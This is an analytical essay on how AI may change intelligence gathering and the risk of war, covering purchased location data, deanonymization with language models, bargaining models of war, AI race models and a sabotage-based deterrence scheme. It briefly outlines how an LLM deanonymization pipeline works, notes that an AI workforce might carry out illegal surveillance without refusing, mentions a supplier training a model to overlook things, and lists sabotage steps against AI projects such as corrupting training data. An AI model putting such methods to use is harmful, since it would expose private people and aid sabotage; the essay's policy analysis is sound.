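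- The Defense Intelligence Agency funded the purchase of smartphone location data from around the world. It kept the American phones in a separate database, and staff had received permission to search that database five times in two and a half years.
- The US Navy sought access to a database of people and facilities connected to targets of American sanctions.
- Analysts at the Department of Homeland Security searched a commercial index of academic papers and found foreign researchers in the United States with previously unknown ties to their home countries' militaries.

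The information about the researchers came from lists of authors, employers and funders that any subscriber could search, so nobody had to steal it. Location data are much more sensitive. American police generally need a warrant to get one person's long-term location records from a phone company, yet brokers openly sell the same kind of data on millions of people.

Brokers often remove the names, but this gives little protection. The addresses where a phone spends most nights and most working days narrow its possible owners to a few people. The panel cites a New York Times investigation of a file with more than 50 billion locations from the phones of over 12 million people. The reporters identified individuals within minutes, and they followed President Trump's movements through the phone of one of his Secret Service agents.

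Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, said that if the agency had gathered some of this information by traditional means, "we'd keep it in a safe", The Record reported. The panel also called purchased data extremely valuable, but the public evidence is much more modest. The agencies gave the panel two unclassified examples. In one, commercial data helped the NSA find 49 more internet addresses connected with a hacking tool. The other was a set of studies on how disasters and disease affect population movements. Better examples may well be secret, and the panel urged the agencies to publish more of them.

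The agencies may not know the full value of the data they buy. The panel's first recommendation was that they catalogue their purchases, because earlier attempts had failed. Baumohl (2023), in *ODNI Report on Intelligence Agencies' Data Purchases Underscores Urgency of Reform*, concludes that the agencies don't know how much data they collect or what they do with it.

A rival can buy the same data, possibly through a front company. The panel cites a Duke University survey in which three of ten large brokers advertised that they could identify American military personnel. Purchased data alone therefore give no lasting advantage. The advantage goes to whoever can combine them with secret sources or analyse them better, and AI could make the most difference in these tasks.

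### Reading everything, linking records and crossing languages

Suppose an intelligence service has intercepted 10 million messages of 500 words each. A person who reads 250 words a minute needs two minutes per message, so reading them all would take 200 analysts about a year. A language model priced at $1 per million words could read them for $5,000. Even if a secure system cost a hundred times as much, the total would be $500,000, less than the salaries of ten analysts in many countries.

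Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, a personal essay from March 2026 by a researcher at OpenAI, points out that authoritarian governments have always needed a large, obedient bureaucracy to spy on their citizens. In East Germany, 1% of the population served as informants in addition to the Stasi's full-time staff. An AI workforce could remove this limit on surveillance by doing much of the reading it requires, and would be less likely to leak or to refuse an illegal order.

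Automated analysis helps less when the people who receive a warning don't believe it. At least a year before Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Israeli intelligence had a copy of the attack plan. A young analyst later reported that a Hamas exercise matched it, and a unit whose job was to challenge accepted views issued four warnings. According to CSIS, Israel collected the intelligence it needed but misinterpreted it, because officials kept fitting new evidence to what they already believed. An AI system might have connected the exercise to the plan sooner than the analyst did, but her superiors would still have had to change their minds.

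AI also makes it easier to link scattered records to one person. Older methods of identifying people in anonymous data generally needed structured data, such as lists of film ratings. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) showed that language models can work from ordinary writing. The paper's system looks for clues to identity in a person's pseudonymous writing, searches for possible matches and compares the most promising ones.

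An AI system with internet access identified users of the discussion site Hacker News and participants in an interview project by the AI company Anthropic. A high proportion of its identifications were correct, and it did work that would take a dedicated investigator hours. People who write a lot online under a pseudonym are relatively easy to identify, and a trained intelligence officer should leave fewer clues. But an intelligence service looking for potential informants or an official's family is mostly interested in people without that training.

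Speaking a rare language also used to protect people from surveillance, because an intelligence service with three speakers of it could follow only a few conversations. A model can go through all of them and pass on the interesting ones. Agencies were buying such tools before today's models existed. ODNI's list of contracts includes a US Coast Guard purchase of software to collect, translate and analyse open sources. But an analyst who can't read the original language can't easily tell whether the model has missed a joke or a code word, and errors are likely to be most common in the languages with the fewest people available to check them.

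### How the services appear to use AI

Outsiders know little about how much intelligence services do this. The British campaign group Privacy International had to rely on leaks, contracts and official statements for its investigation *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published on 3 November 2026.

Some of what it describes is publicly documented. In 2024 the heads of the CIA and MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, said their agencies used AI to summarise material, suggest ideas and find important information in large amounts of data, and were training AI to test whether their own operations would stay secret. In July 2025 the British government gave its national security investment fund another £330 million over four years. The Financial Times reported in 2021 that Britain had hired Amazon's cloud business to host data for its intelligence agencies.

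The group's more alarming findings are inferences. It writes that the agencies' AI can "likely" analyse sentiment, map relationships, track and predict people's movements, and identify targets. These inferences are reasonable, since commercial software can do most of these things and the agencies have both the data and the money. But a cloud contract shows only that an agency can store data, and the investment fund covers technologies that "may" include AI. Spy chiefs also have reason to exaggerate their agencies' abilities, because their rivals are listening.

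OpenAI's agreement with the US Department of War shows that people in the industry take these uses seriously. According to Windows on Theory, the agreement bars the use of OpenAI's models for domestic mass surveillance, including the analysis of purchased data on people in the United States. At the time, OpenAI was not working with the department's intelligence agencies. The restriction does not protect foreigners, who are the main targets in a contest between states.

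### AI systems as targets

An AI assistant is most useful to an organisation when it can search all the organisation's files and use its internal software. A thief who takes control of the assistant may get the same access and a tool for finding what is valuable. Before such systems, a spy who had copied a million documents still had to work out which ones mattered.

The supplier of an AI system is another risk. A government that uses a foreign model to search its secret files relies on a product it can't fully inspect, much as Crypto AG's customers did. Running the model on its own computers with no outside connection, as armies do with classified targeting systems, makes it harder for the supplier to receive the secrets. But someone could still have trained the model to overlook certain things.

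### Harder to hide

The same tools also make spying harder to conceal. Foreign Affairs' *Spy vs. AI* warns that America's adversaries are using similar advances to uncover its intelligence operations. CSIS gives several examples of data exposing spies. After Russian agents poisoned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in August 2020, Christo Grozev of the investigative group Bellingcat identified them from leaked phone records and flight data. One had switched on his phone near Navalny's hotel on the night of the poisoning. In 2010 the United Arab Emirates used camera footage and travel and phone records to identify, in less than a month, the Israeli team that had killed a Hamas official in Dubai.

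Combining records works well because each good independent clue rules out most of the remaining false matches. Suppose ten spies are among a million visitors to a country, and an unusual travel pattern fits 90% of spies but only 0.1% of other people. A search for that pattern finds nine spies and about 1,000 innocent visitors, too many to follow. If a second, independent clue is equally good, a search for people who fit both finds about eight spies and one innocent visitor. Real clues are usually related. A business traveller who makes odd trips may also carry two phones, for example, so the improvement is usually smaller.

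This is a serious problem for spies who use false names. A border guard can compare a traveller's face with old photographs, and an invented person has no twenty-year history on social media. China's Ministry of State Security has reportedly built an AI system to track American spies. But the Navalny and Dubai investigations both came after the attacks, and in Dubai the target was dead. Exposure may embarrass the government responsible or deter the next operation, but it doesn't undo what the spies have achieved.

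The counter-view is also much weaker for spying that doesn't require anyone to be physically present. Camera footage would not have revealed the weakness in a Crypto AG machine, and a data broker's customer can buy data from abroad. The panel that advised the US Director of National Intelligence noted that purchased data can replace riskier secret collection and help agencies build false identities for their officers.

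The change therefore seems to favour whoever controls the territory. A government can search its own cameras and border records for foreign spies, and other countries can't buy those records from a broker. If the government also restricts the sale of its citizens' data while buying other countries' data abroad, it can learn more about its rivals while they learn less about it.

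## Whether better information makes war less likely

Better information can make war less likely, but a modest improvement can make it more likely. In the standard theory of why wars start, not knowing what the other side can and will do is one of the two main reasons that talks fail, so better information should help governments avoid war. A government that discovers a rival's weakness can use the discovery to get a better deal without fighting, but it can also attack, which is what people who fear an information cold war mostly worry about.

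### Why a deal should exist

War destroys things both sides value. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why two states that can foresee the likely result of a war don't agree on something close to that result without fighting.

In Fearon's example, two parties have $100 to divide. Either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole $100. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each (half of $100, minus $20), so both do better under any split that gives each more than $30.

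More generally, let *p* be state A's chance of winning a war against state B, and let *a* and *b* be the two sides' costs as shares of the prize. A prefers a deal to war if its share is above *p* − *a*, and B prefers a deal if A's share is below *p* + *b*. Both sides prefer any deal between those two points to war, and that range is as wide as their combined costs. As long as fighting costs something, such deals exist even when one side is much stronger, though the stronger side gets a larger share.

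This result assumes that neither side enjoys gambling and that the states can divide whatever they are fighting over. The second assumption can fail. The Franco-Prussian War, for example, grew out of a dispute over who would be king of Spain, and a throne can't be divided. Fearon thinks that states could usually get around this with money, concessions on other issues or even a lottery, which Mafia families have apparently used to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible things are really commitment problems, in which rivals can't make a deal because one of them would have reason to break it later, just as the loser of a lottery for a throne could still send an army.

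The other obstacle Fearon accepts is private information combined with a reason to lie about it. If each party to the $100 dispute is sure of winning, each expects $80 from a fight and no split can satisfy both. Private information alone isn't enough to sustain this disagreement, because they can't both be right and sensible leaders would want to share what they know. But a state can get a better deal by exaggerating its strength, or a better chance in battle by hiding it, so neither side can believe what the other tells it.

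Before the war of 1904, for example, Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan had a far better intelligence service and knew how much its own army had improved. It offered compromises in 1903, which Russia refused. Japan couldn't correct the Russians' mistake by talking, because they had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining the war plan would have ruined it. Japan couldn't use what it knew to get a compromise, and it attacked.

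In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but it had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" three days earlier.

### One offer to an unknown opponent

An example shows how much a better estimate of the opponent could help. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. A knows whether it is strong, with an 80% chance of winning, or weak, with a 40% chance. B doesn't know which, and makes one offer that A can accept or reject by going to war. After costs, a strong A expects 70 from a war and a weak A expects 30, so each accepts any offer of at least that amount.

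B has two sensible choices. An offer of 70 guarantees peace and leaves B with 30. An offer of 30 leaves B with 70 if A is weak, but a strong A will fight, and B then expects only 10. If *q* is the probability that A is strong, the low offer is worth

70(1 − *q*) + 10*q* = 70 − 60*q*

to B on average. This is more than 30 whenever *q* is below two-thirds.

If B thinks A is equally likely to be strong or weak, the low offer is worth an average of 40 to B, more than the alternative. B therefore rationally makes the low offer, knowing that it leads to war half the time.

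B now gets an AI system that reports whether A is "strong" or "weak" and is right 90% of the time. B offers 70 after a report of "strong" and 30 after a report of "weak". War breaks out only if A is strong and the system reports that it is weak, which happens 5% of the time. So far, the example supports the optimistic view that better information makes war less likely.

But suppose B starts out 80% sure that A is strong. Without an AI system, B offers 70 and there is no war. With a system that is right 70% of the time, a report of "weak" lowers B's estimate from 80% to 63%, just below two-thirds, so B switches to the low offer. In 24% of all cases, A is strong but the system reports "weak", and A fights.

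| B's initial belief that A is strong | Accuracy of B's system | Risk of war | B's average result | A's average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | No system | 50% | 40 | 50 |
| 50% | 90% | 5% | 47 | 52 |
| 80% | No system | 0% | 30 | 70 |
| 80% | 70% | 24% | 30.8 | 64.4 |
| 80% | 90% | 8% | 35.6 | 62.8 |
| 80% | 99% | 0.8% | 37.8 | 62.1 |

When B starts at 80%, a system that is right less than two-thirds of the time does no harm, because B ignores it. The risk of war jumps to nearly 27% just above that level, then falls as the system improves. AI systems that assess foreign armies will presumably reach 70% accuracy before 99%, so a cautious government could become more dangerous before it becomes safer.

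B gains from the system in every case, since it can ignore any report that isn't worth acting on. A strong A gets 70 whether it accepts or fights, so only a weak A's result depends on what B knows. When B starts at 80%, a weak A gets 70 without the system, because B treats it as strong, and an average of 34 once B has a system that is right 90% of the time. A weak A therefore has good reason to spend money on decoys, and a strong A has no particular reason to help B judge its strength accurately.

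The 70% system is the worst for the two states combined. B gains an average of 0.8 while A loses 5.6, and the difference is the average loss from war. For B, the 24% risk of war is still worthwhile, but only barely.

Real negotiators can raise an offer after a refusal, which would prevent some of these wars but also give a weak A a reason to refuse the first offer. The example also assumes that B knows how accurate its system is. Suppose B thinks the system is right 90% of the time, but it is right only 60% of the time. If B initially thinks there is an 80% chance that A is strong, it acts on reports it should ignore, and the risk of war is 32% instead of zero. If B starts at 50%, the same overconfidence lowers the risk from 50% to 20%, because B makes the generous offer more often than it should.

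Schub, in *Are You Certain?*, argues that certainty promotes peace when the information justifies it, but can make war more likely when leaders and their advisers overstate how precise their information is. According to Schub, this happens most often when the leader has no combat experience or when diplomatic officials are left out of the estimates. A defence ministry that kept its AI system to itself would be leaving those officials out.

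### Keeping rivals guessing

Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, show that A may create B's uncertainty on purpose. In their models, two states that start with no secrets build up their forces and then bargain. Each has reason to keep the other guessing about how much it has built, even though this risks a war.

The example above shows why, if A can now choose to become strong by secretly spending 10. If B were sure that A had armed, it would offer 70, and A could have got the same offer without spending the 10. If B were sure that A had not armed, it would offer 30, and A would do better to arm and fight for 70. In the only stable outcome, both sides are unpredictable, with A arming two-thirds of the time and B offering 70 three-quarters of the time. War breaks out when A has armed and B offers 30, which happens about 17% of the time.

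If B could see A's weapons, A would always arm, B would always offer 70, and they would never fight. But neither would be better off, because the extra spending on arms would equal what they saved by not fighting. A would still average 60 after paying for its weapons, and B would still average 30. On these numbers, neither government has an interest in such transparency, though the people who would have died in the war have a strong one. Meirowitz and Sartori think their result helps explain why states spend so much on military secrecy and so often disagree about who is stronger.

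States can also be unsure of their own strength. They hold secret exercises and test weapons to find out, and American administrations privately tried to gauge how voters would react before the wars with Iraq in 1991 and 2003. Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa (2026), in *Learning When to Fight*, model a state that can spend resources to learn how strong it is before a rival makes it an offer. The rival can't see whether it has done so.

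Take a prize of 100 and war costs of 10 again, and suppose that the state's chance of winning could be anything from 35% to 65%, with every value equally likely. Their formulas then give three results, depending on what it costs the state to learn its true chance:

- **Above 3.75:** The state doesn't bother to learn. The rival offers 40, which is what fighting is worth on average, and there is peace.
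- **Between about 1.7 and 3.75:** The state sometimes learns. The risk of war is between 33% and 43%, and it is highest just below 3.75.
- **Below about 1.7:** The state always learns. The rival offers 45, but the state fights if its chance of winning turns out to be above 55%, which happens a third of the time.

When the cost of learning is in the middle range, the rival doesn't know whether the state has learned its strength, and offers less as that cost rises. If AI cut the cost from 5 to 3, the risk of war would rise from zero to about 40%. Further cuts would lower the risk only to 33%.

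This result is less hopeful than the one for B's AI system, where near-perfect accuracy almost eliminated war. B was learning about its opponent, which made the two sides' knowledge more equal, whereas here one side learns something the other still doesn't know. Software that a general staff uses to assess its own army's readiness could therefore be more dangerous than software it uses to assess the enemy's. The model leaves out any way for the rival to find out what the state has learned, and Gibilisco and colleagues suggest that leaks of this information would sometimes benefit the state itself.

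In the same model, learning can also prevent war. If the uncertainty is large compared with the costs of war, a state may discover that it is weaker than it thought and accept a poor offer that it would otherwise have rejected. Because learning can lead to war or prevent it, Gibilisco and colleagues warn that a correlation between uncertainty and war is hard to interpret as evidence for or against bargaining theories.

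Some of those correlations go the other way. Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* (2017) summarises research by Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub, who accounted for other countries that might join a war and found that states tend to stay out when they can't tell how it would end. A clear AI forecast could remove that reason for caution.

### Better spies or better analysts

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. In Fearon's theory, perfectly rational governments with the same facts would reach the same estimate, so a disagreement means that at least one has private information. But Fearon doubted that this describes real governments very well. If it did, leaders who saw a rival refuse to back down should sometimes conclude that the rival was stronger than they had thought, and Fearon did not know of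 a clear case of this.

The disagreements may come less from secrets than from analysts drawing different conclusions from the same complicated facts. Lindsey (2015) gives this some support in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, pointing out that soldiers and leaders have often found easy and credible ways to show what their forces can do.

Probably the most hopeful possibility for AI decision support is that two governments with good AI systems might reach similar estimates of who would win a war by analysing the available facts more carefully, without either having to steal the other's secrets. AI forecasters are already good at making sense of public information, so this use suits them. It would work less well if each government trained its system on its own side's assumptions.

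Two states can agree on their chances of winning and still go to war. Fearon shows that a state can start a war because it misjudges how much its rival cares about the issue or how much harm the rival will accept. The political scientists Fey and Ramsay show that wars can start even when both sides are pessimistic about their chances.

Particular wars may also be predictable only up to a point. If both sides foresaw a war and agreed on how it would go, they would have a strong reason to settle first, so the wars that happen are those that somebody failed to foresee. In an earlier article, *War Is in the Error Term*, Erik Gartzke concludes that if uncertainty causes war, explaining why an individual war began is much like explaining why a tossed coin landed on heads.

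### Spying in plain sight

Spy satellites provide the best test so far of whether a large improvement in information reduces war. In *Spying from Space*, Early and Gartzke (2021) examined which pairs of states had high-casualty military disputes between 1950 and 2010. Such disputes were significantly less likely when either the potential attacker or the potential target had reconnaissance satellites, especially when both did.

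In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Early and Gartzke say this is because satellites spy openly. If a human spy finds a gap in the enemy's defences, the spy's government can't reveal it in negotiations because the enemy would close it, so the discovery is mainly useful for an attack. But a satellite still works when everybody knows it is there. A state massing troops for a surprise attack knows that its target can see them, and the target can worry less about surprise and keep its own forces on lower alert.

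If they are right, how an AI system gets its information matters a great deal. Software that counts tanks in satellite images should reduce tension, because the other side knows roughly what it can detect. Software that reads a rival's secret messages is more like the human spy, because its owner has to keep quiet about it.

Whether the satellites caused the difference is less certain. Countries with satellites are also rich and powerful, and other countries may leave them alone for that reason. Early and Gartzke accounted for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries, which partly addresses the problem. The effect of nuclear weapons is harder to separate because the early satellite powers, the United States and the Soviet Union, were also the leading nuclear powers. Each satellite owner is also paired with every other country, so a large number of pairs can reflect the history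 of just a few states.

The finding about attackers also fits the explanation a little awkwardly. Although a target's satellites can spoil a surprise attack, an attacker's own satellites should make its attack easier. Early and Gartzke reply that everyone knows about this advantage, so the weaker side makes concessions instead of fighting. This is consistent with Fearon's theory, but one would also expect it if powerful states usually get their way.

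The history in *Cold War in Space* (Muszyński-Sulima, 2023) supports the claim that better information makes war less likely. It credits satellites with ending the severe lack of intelligence early in the Cold War by giving both superpowers better estimates of each other's forces, earlier warning of an attack and a way to check compliance with arms treaties. One rivalry can't establish a general rule, but this one is documented well enough to show how the information was used.

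Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is the obvious counterexample to the idea that better information makes war less likely. In the weeks before the invasion, Gartzke and Early wrote on the political science site Good Authority that satellites had made the Russian build-up impossible to hide. They thought that, without surprise, the size of the invasion Russia would need "could give Putin pause". They also cautioned that satellites can show what a state is doing but not why.

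Russia invaded anyway. Writing later for the news service 360info, Gartzke and Early compared Putin to a criminal who breaks the law in front of a security camera, and argued that even a deterrent that generally works will sometimes fail. This is reasonable for a single case, but the claim is hard to test if every peaceful year counts as evidence for it and every war counts as an exception. Anyone could see the Russian troops, but images of them couldn't show whether Putin was willing to use them. Gartzke and Early recall that many observers had suspected him of bluffing, which is much the same mistake Berlin made about Russia in 1914.

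### Deals that one side would break

Better information helps much less with commitment problems. Suppose two states have a prize of 100 to divide in each of two decades, and a war in the first decade would settle both. The state that is stronger today has a 70% chance of winning that war, so fighting is worth 130 to it (70% of 200, minus 10 for losses in the war). But it is declining, and in the second decade its rival will give it only as much as it could get by fighting then.

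If the declining state's chance of winning will fall to 50%, it can expect 40 in the second decade. The rival can offer it up to 100 in the first decade, for a total of 140, so peace is possible. If its chance will fall to 30%, it can expect only 20 in the second decade. Even if the rival gives it the full 100 in the first, its total is only 120, so it does better by attacking now.

Both states would prefer a deal that gave the declining state 100 now and 35 later. But by the time the 35 is due, the rival will be strong enough to refuse to hand it over. Neither state is hiding anything or misjudging the other.

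Here a more accurate forecast can cause a war. A declining state that expects its chance of winning to fall to 50% will make a deal, but it will attack if it learns from an excellent AI system that the true figure is 30%. Fearon's historical example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders accepted a serious risk of war partly because they feared what Russia would be able to demand once its army had grown. A technology race or weapons that give a large advantage to whoever strikes first could create similar fears.

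Information can help a little by making promises easier to check, as satellites did for arms treaties. A state gains less from cheating if it knows others will notice immediately. But the rival in the example would break its promise openly, so monitoring would make no difference.

### Making war more expensive

The 2021 forum series on AI prediction is based on the same theory of war. It argues that AI probably won't do much to remove private information between great powers, because military strength and the costs of war are hard to predict and easy to misrepresent. States that lose one way of hiding information will look for another. According to the series, AI prediction will probably reduce the risk of war mainly by making war more expensive compared with peace.

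The argument is that early-warning systems and better defence planning should make surprise attacks less likely to succeed, so AI would help defenders more than attackers for the following 5 to 15 years. Cheap monitoring and forecasting should also make international agreements easier to write, enforce and revise. Governments could sign shorter agreements, renegotiate them as conditions change, and include countries they don't fully trust.

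In the bargaining example, a higher cost of war can prevent war even if B learns nothing new about A. Suppose B thinks that A is 60% likely to be strong. When war costs each side 10, B makes the low offer, and there is a 60% risk of war. When war costs each side 20, a strong A accepts 60 and a weak A accepts 20. Offering 60 now leaves B with a certain 40, while the low offer is worth 32 on average, so B offers 60 and avoids war.

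Lower costs have the opposite effect. If B thinks A is 75% likely to be strong, it makes the safe offer when war costs each side 10 but gambles when war costs each side 5, which raises the risk of war from zero to 75%. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether AI favours defenders.

The war in Ukraine gives some support for this. Gartzke and Early report that American satellite images and other intelligence helped Ukrainian units find and destroy Russian armoured columns in 2022. Such intelligence greatly increased Russia's losses, but it could have helped prevent the invasion only if Moscow had expected it to have that effect.

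The forum series also gives good reasons to doubt its own conclusion. Governments advertise defensive systems to deter attacks and keep offensive ones secret, so a survey of public sources will probably make AI look more defensive than it is. Small states may also be less able to vary their behaviour in ways a powerful opponent's AI can't predict, which would make them easier to attack. And if each government trusts only its own forecasts, a shared system for monitoring an agreement may just become another source of disputes.

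### Leaders who gain from war

All of these examples treat a state as a single actor that suffers the consequences of its own wars. A reader of the forum series objected that leaders often benefit from a war whether or not their country wins it. A dictator might start one to suppress dissent at home, and even a defeat can give him something to rally supporters around. He would still want the war even if everyone learned from an AI system that it was bad for the country.

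Fearon had set the same problem aside in a footnote, though he called it very important in practice. The problem can make a deal impossible even if both sides know everything. Suppose that the prize is worth 100 and that A is weak and would accept 30. B has a 60% chance of winning, and its leader bears none of the costs of war and expects a political benefit worth 15 from it, so war is worth 75 to the leader. The two sides now want at least 105 between them, so no division of the prize can satisfy both.

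In this case, better information about the enemy is useless, but better information for the people who will bear the war's losses might help. The series author largely accepted the objection and thought that much would depend on how many people had access to forecasting services and whether they trusted them. Voters who can check a government's claims about the likely losses from a war are harder to lead into one. But a government can also use forecasts of public opinion to work out which war its voters would support.

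## Whether rivals must keep up

A government that buys an AI system to avoid a surprise attack also gets better at launching one. If the system monitors a neighbour's railways, fuel depots and barracks, its records can show both where the neighbour's troops are gathering and which parts of the border they have left. The neighbour can't tell how the government plans to use those records, so it has reason to prepare for an attack.

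Competition over information is an example of the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer leave others less safe, and their response leaves the first state less safe in turn. The political scientist Robert Jervis, who described the dilemma in the 1970s, thought it was worst when states could not tell defensive measures from offensive ones (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*). Information gathering is a bad case because the same intelligence is useful for both defense and offense.

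The third premise of the argument for an information cold war is that rivals must keep up. Rivals do have reason to respond, but they can do so without collecting more information. The Soviet Union changed all its ciphers in 1948, East Germany stole Western designs, and Crypto AG's customers mostly kept buying rigged machines despite their suspicions. A state that fears its neighbour's AI can encrypt more of its messages or randomize its patrols. Hiding information is still part of an information cold war, but it doesn't drive anyone towards near-perfect information.

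### When rivals can see each other's progress

If fear of the unknown drives a race, showing rivals each other's progress might calm it. Several researchers have tested this idea with mathematical models of races to build a dangerous technology. The models don't cover races to collect information, but they show how knowing a rival's progress can affect a race.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance that its AI causes a disaster for everyone. Enmity between teams ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

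For two teams, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Enmity | Maximum capability | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

Complete ignorance is always safest, though few real teams know nothing about their own ability. Openness is usually less safe than secrecy, except in the third row, where enmity is moderate and capabilities vary little.

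Secrecy and openness lead different teams to cut corners. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks when it is weak, so a dangerous winner is likely only if both teams are weak. When both capabilities are public, the leader takes big risks whenever its rival is close behind, even if both are strong. As the maximum capability rises, the chance that both teams are weak falls faster than the chance that they are close in capability.

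In this model, even a tiny lead guarantees victory. Real research involves luck, so Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added a measure of decisiveness, which is how strongly a lead in performance raises the chance of winning. If *d* is one state's lead and *m* is the decisiveness of the race, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*md*))

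With *m* at 0, the race is a coin toss. As *m* grows very large, the model becomes the earlier one.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities has two opposing effects. States may discover that they are far apart, in which case they compete less. Or they may discover that they are close, in which case they drastically cut safety in order to win. Take a very decisive race with enmity of 0.9 and a leader whose capability is 0.95:

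| Race | Rival's capability | Risk of disaster if capabilities are private | Risk if they are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 0.86 | 50% | 90% |
| Lopsided | 0.05 | 50% | 0% |

With private capabilities, the leader doesn't know which rival it faces, so it chooses a safety level of 0.5 in both races. With public capabilities, the leader can be completely safe against the distant rival, which can't catch up. In the close race, the leader can't go above 0.1. If it chose 0.2, the rival could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.11, and would prefer an 11% chance of success to losing.

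When luck matters more, cutting corners gains less. The next table shows what happens if two exactly equal states know each other's capabilities and enmity is again 0.9:

| Decisiveness (*m*) | Chance that a lead of 0.1 wins | Safety that each state chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 1.00 |
| 6 | 65% | 0.37 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.04 |

In the main comparison by Emery-Xu and colleagues, public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, the benefit of discovering a large gap outweighs the danger of discovering a small one. So the 2013 model's warning about too much information holds when small leads settle the outcome, but mostly fails otherwise.

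A small lead matters much more in some contests over information than in others. In high-speed trading, a few millionths of a second determine who gets the whole prize. In intelligence analysis, a small lead probably matters far less. A service whose forecasts are slightly better than its rival's will win some diplomatic arguments and lose others, so it has little reason to skip testing its software to gain such a lead.

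The basic model counts only the winner's safety, but two states that rely on AI for warnings will both run their systems at once, and an error by either could start a crisis. An extension that counts the loser's safety equally is less reassuring, because each state then has less reason to make its own system safe. With enmity at 0.9 and no information about capabilities, both choose 45% less safety than in the basic model, unless the race is mild enough that they would choose full safety anyway.

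*Safety Not Guaranteed* presents a related model that also casts doubt on the idea that everyone must race. In the model, if the competitors are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

### Missiles, satellites and a secret bomb

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with Cold War history, which fits those results less neatly than their tables do. The supposed "missile gap" of the late 1950s arose from the US Air Force's belief that the Soviet Union had, or would soon have, hundreds of intercontinental missiles. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting that factories were producing missiles "like sausages". In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviets had 4, compared with 40 American ones.

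They treat this as a lopsided race that secrecy made more dangerous. American officials understandably hurried, but by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 such missiles, so it built most of them after learning that it was ahead. Earlier orders may explain some of this, but correcting a government's estimate of its rival evidently doesn't always stop the spending that the estimate was used to justify.

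In the close race to put a satellite into orbit, one side's visible progress clearly sped up the other. The American government knew that the Soviet Union had a satellite programme but underestimated its progress, and President Eisenhower was in no hurry. After the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, he gave the delayed American programme priority. An American test failed in December, and the first American satellite reached orbit in January 1958.

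South Africa secretly assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990, but no rival raced to match it. Secrecy may be part of the reason, but few of South Africa's neighbours could have built a bomb in any case.

### Faster and more open

Kreps has made the most direct case for visibility, arguing that the most dangerous period is the one before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason, learn and plan across many fields. Governments may miscalculate then because they know that something powerful is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. Kreps would shorten this period by developing AI faster, while letting other governments see test results and the scale of training. Once AGI exists, rivals could use it to simulate crises and work out how each would interpret the other's moves. If their simulations roughly agreed, they would be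 less likely to misread each other.

Kreps assumes that AGI is 15 to 30 years away. Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is even roughly right, little of the uncertain period remains to be shortened, and going faster would mostly reduce the time for testing.

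A more basic problem is that nearly all the benefit in Kreps's argument comes from openness, but racing gives states reasons to hide their progress. Kreps acknowledges that a state may lose out if it discloses its progress and a rival doesn't. And if the leading states were nearly level in a decisive race, seeing each other's progress would make them less careful.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want rivals to watch each other for a different reason. They worry that superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, might give its owner power over every other state. They expect states to threaten to sabotage any project that gets too close, and so stop one another from building it alone. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

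The threat would escalate in steps:

1. Spies find out what a rival's AI project is doing.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly damage its training, for example by corrupting the data.
3. If this fails, hackers openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. In an extreme case, the military bombs the data centre.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

A state can't deter an AI project it doesn't know about. Hendrycks and colleagues think spying would be easy enough, because an unknown flaw in an iPhone or in the workplace chat program Slack would let a state observe most AI companies. They also advise against trying to secure those companies against rival superpowers, partly because doing so would make sabotage more likely to escalate.

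Spies must also tell a dangerous project from an ordinary service, which is harder. Suppose a country has 100 large data centres and two are being used to develop superintelligence. A spy agency that classifies each site correctly 95% of the time would flag about two dangerous sites and five harmless ones, so most of its targets would be running ordinary services such as customer-service chatbots. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise the problem and propose inspections, possibly by AI systems that would report only whether a site was following the rules.

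Secrecy also conflicts with deterrence. Secret sabotage is attractive because training often goes wrong anyway, so the victim may blame bad luck. But sabotage mistaken for bad luck does not warn the victim. To make the threat clear, the attacker would have to show that it had access, and the victim would then try to shut it out.

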